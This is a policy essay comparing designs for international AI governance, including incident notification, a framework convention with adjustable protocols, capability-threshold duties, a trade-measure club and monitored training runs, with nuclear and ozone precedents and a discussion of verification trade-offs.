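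The premise about harm requires only that serious harm is plausible. AI agents have already broken into other organisations' computers, and they could do the same across a border. The usual objection is that the worst scenarios are vague. Vermeer writes that descriptions of catastrophe from AI lack the detail and rigour of those for nuclear war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says there are too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations in which language models playing governments escalated conflicts, occasionally to nuclear strikes, but these are weak evidence about real governments. The case for the premise is therefore much stronger for cyberattacks than for wars or human extinction.

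If governments wait for a crisis before controlling AI, they may be more willing to act but have less left that they can control. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* argues that a sense of crisis in the 1940s helped make it acceptable to negotiate over radical plans for atomic energy, though those plans failed. Liao expects fatal AI mistakes to recur until a catastrophic one forces everyone to reconsider, but by then governments could not recall copies of a model that had already spread. Writing about autonomous weapons in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) argues that it may be much harder to destroy capabilities that have spread than to stop them from spreading. Governments could prepare a text before a crisis and adopt it afterwards, as the ozone negotiators partly did.

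The premise that governments can write useful rules now is harder to defend. Encryption policy shows that a bad rule can do damage for decades, and Fujimoto and Benz suspect it is too early for AI arms control. Inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same, but no test of an AI model gives such a clear answer.

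RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out that the founders of the nuclear order faced a future that looked as uncertain as AI's does now. Their example shows only that governments can make rules under uncertainty, and some early nuclear policies had bad effects. According to Vermeer, the American Atoms for Peace programme probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons, although it also produced much of the system that now limits them. It is safer to set procedures early than to set limits early, because governments can decide who must report an incident and who may revise a rule before they know which AI ability will prove most dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz similarly favour confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of limits.

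The weakest premise is that rivals would keep the rules. Trager writes that arms control generally does not happen when it would limit the power of the powerful. Anthropic warns that a developer that secretly continues while others pause could take the lead. President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports.

Rivals keep rules that require little sacrifice or protect both sides. Trager suggests a bargain for autonomous weapons in which a few states may develop the technology and help stop others from acquiring it. In return, the other states would receive security guarantees. This would suit the leading powers, but the countries that gave up the technology would have to trust those guarantees. These points support early agreement on warnings and procedures much more strongly than they support a limit on what the leading developers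 may build.

### Notification of incidents

The United States and China have already accepted incident notification in principle. In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promise a channel for "incidents" but don't define the word. The convention adopted after Chernobyl has a similar gap.

An AI agreement could avoid this by listing the events that require a warning. For example, a government might have to give a warning within 24 hours of learning that a model developed on its territory had entered foreign computers without permission, or had copied itself outside its developer's control. Each country would also need a law requiring companies to report such events quickly, so that the government learns of them in time to warn others.

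The precedents support this design well, because governments agreed on it within months of Chernobyl and it requires them to give up very little. It would not prevent an incident, and a government might hesitate to report one that revealed a valuable new ability. A channel between two countries also would not help a third country whose hospitals or banks are under attack, so the American and Chinese arrangement would be more useful if other countries could join.

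The channel could also lead to further cooperation. Bessent expected the two governments to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Using the same tests would make it easier for them to agree later on what counts as a dangerous model.

### A framework convention with adjustable protocols

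Bayer proposes a treaty that would at first cover only catastrophic risks from AI, leaving out human rights and other subjects on which governments disagree. Members could add optional protocols later. The treaty would also create a way to signal and oversee the development of very advanced AI, set basic safety requirements, and prepare a response to systems that got out of control. Bayer thinks governments may find compromise easier because the danger still seems remote.

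The best precedent is the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure, under which tighter controls take effect six months after notification. At the rate Anthropic estimates, the length of tasks AI can complete would still almost triple in that time, but the rule would be much less out of date than one that needed a new treaty.

The voting rule for an AI treaty would be difficult to choose. The Wassenaar Arrangement shows the danger of requiring consensus, but a simple majority might drive away the leading developers. The IAEA's board reserves 13 of its 35 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and an AI treaty could similarly require both the United States and China to support major changes. This would give each a veto, so smaller technical changes should need only a majority.

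The Carnegie Endowment doubts that one institution can handle everything. It expects several overlapping bodies, some open to all countries and others limited to small coalitions, and thinks most early rules will be non-binding because treaties take so long. This would allow faster progress on some subjects, but countries could also choose whichever body had the weakest requirements. Rabitz's work suggests another danger, that weak early rules will become the basis of a weak treaty. A framework convention is worth starting early only if it includes a revision procedure and a date for negotiating the first protocol.

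### Duties that begin at a capability threshold

Governments could agree now on duties that apply only once a model has a certain ability. For example, if a model could break into well-defended computer networks without human help, its developer would have to protect the weights from theft and let outside experts test the model before release. The Asilomar conference similarly recommended stricter precautions for riskier experiments.

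A threshold suits a fast-moving technology because it applies whenever a model reaches it, whether that takes six months or ten years. It may also be easier to accept beforehand, when no company knows that it will be the first restricted. But the Moon Agreement shows that powerful countries may reject even a duty that would take effect only in the distant future if they expect it to restrict them.

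Measurement is the main difficulty. METR put the task length of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and 20 minutes, with an upper limit of just over 12 hours. If a duty began at eight hours, nobody could say with confidence whether the model had reached that threshold. Regulators could apply the duty once the upper limit passed eight hours, which would be safer but would also cover some less capable models.

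A treaty would also need permanent, well-funded testers with guaranteed access to models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR's limited capacity may delay measurements or force it to skip some models. The test questions would have to be secret, because a company that knew them could train its model to stay just below the threshold. This design is promising for specific abilities that experts can test directly, but a threshold for general intelligence would be too vague to enforce.

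### A club with trade measures

Members of a club could share advanced chips, AI services or access to their markets, and restrict trade with countries that refused the safety rules, as the Montreal Protocol restricts trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty. Unlike ordinary American export controls, which aim to keep the United States ahead, an AI club would let a Chinese company gain access by following the rules.

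Chips are the most practical thing to restrict because they are physical and few companies can make the best ones. Software is much harder to control at a border, as the history of encryption shows. Bayer argues that international bodies work best when they control something members need, as the organisation that manages internet addresses does, and that computing power gives no such control over AI. If she is right, trade measures would delay a country outside the club but not force it to join.

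The club would also have to offer benefits without spreading the danger it was meant to control. Wasil and colleagues recommend sharing safe applications of AI, as the IAEA does with peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Giving members access to models over the internet would be safer than giving them the weights, because the provider could still refuse dangerous requests or cut off a member that broke the rules. But those members would depend on a foreign provider, so some would prefer to build their own models.

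The Montreal Protocol worked partly because its members made up most of the market. A club without either the United States or China would probably be too small to put pressure on the country left out. It might also end up in a trade war in which each side lowers its safety standards to keep up with the other. A club is therefore a better way to extend an existing agreement between the United States and China than to create one.

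### Declared and monitored training runs

Daley considers a demanding agreement between the United States and China on training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. Both countries would declare in advance any training run that would use more than an agreed amount of computation on certain chips. The agreement would ban such runs unless they were monitored. National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large data centres to keep records that are hard to alter secretly. A joint technical office would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access when something looked wrong.

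The agreement would aim to reduce the chance of a dangerous surprise without limiting how capable a model could become, so the leading developers would give up much less than they would under a pause. But the leader would still have to reveal what it is doing, which makes sense only if the leader doubts that it can win a lasting advantage.

Suppose a leading country thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival will surprise it with a powerful new model. An emergency response would cost 10 units, but only 4 if monitoring gave the country a warning, so monitoring is worth 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 units. If information leaked through monitoring caused a loss of 1 unit, the country would still gain 1.4. But suppose developing a model in secret might give it a permanent lead worth 50 units, and monitoring would rule this out. The country should then refuse monitoring if it thinks the chance of such a lead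 is above 2.8% (1.4 ÷ 50), so in this invented example even a small chance of a permanent lead is enough to prevent an agreement.

### Why better monitoring can increase the fear of spying

A monitor checking whether a country has broken the agreement may need data on chips, electricity and network traffic. The same data could reveal where the country's military does its computing, how quickly it could expand, or how the country's best laboratory trains models. Vaynman and Volpe described this conflict between detecting violations and revealing secrets for older weapons, and Daley argues that AI makes it worse. A rival with better AI can draw more conclusions from the same records, including those it has stored for years.

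Suppose that, on the 0-to-10 scale of intrusiveness used earlier for inspections, monitors need at least a 4 to catch violations and countries will tolerate up to a 6. Better software then lets the monitors work with a 3. But each country realises its rival could use the same software to learn its secrets, and now tolerates only a 2. Although monitoring has improved, no level of access is now both enough to catch violations and acceptable to the countries.

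Politics can then widen the gap. If countries provide less information, opponents of the agreement can point to the remaining uncertainty and demand more inspections, which again increases the fear of spying. Daley's example is the 1963 attempt to ban all nuclear tests, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers reflected political judgements about how much doubt each government could accept, not scientific calculations.

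He proposes that the system reveal only whether a country has complied, and that the inspected country be able to check what the monitors have collected and kept. Some chips might one day prove how a company had used them without revealing the details. Researchers have reduced leaks of this kind in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that the methods would work against a determined government. Rules for monitors would also not stop intelligence agencies from combining the results with information from other sources.

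### Why training compute is an imperfect measure

Training compute is attractive to monitor because large runs require a lot of equipment and leave evidence before a model is finished. But the amount of computation does not determine what the model can do. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability each year, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today could be matched in two years with a quarter of that, well below a threshold of 10²⁵. Lowering the threshold would cover such models, but it would also bring more companies under monitoring and put more secrets at risk.

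A developer could divide a training run among several companies or countries so that each part looked too small to declare. A rule on training runs would also miss abilities that a model can gain after training, when it has more computation to reason through each problem. A threshold for training compute is therefore useful for deciding which developments to examine first, but governments would still need to test the models.

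The checks would also have to be fast. A training run just above the European threshold could take less than a month, so monthly reports might arrive after the developer had finished and copied the model. Daley wants continuous records and a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, with penalties that increase in stages.

The precedents offer little support for a treaty this demanding, because it would monitor a valuable technology that rivals are still racing to improve. Joint technical trials are more realistic. Long before governments agreed on the 1996 nuclear test ban, scientists began two decades of work developing and testing methods that later became part of its verification system. Daley suggests much shorter cycles of testing for AI, perhaps beginning with unofficial or parallel national exercises. Chip makers, AI companies and government agencies could test how much a monitoring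 system detects, what secrets it leaks and how early it warns, without either government first promising to accept it.
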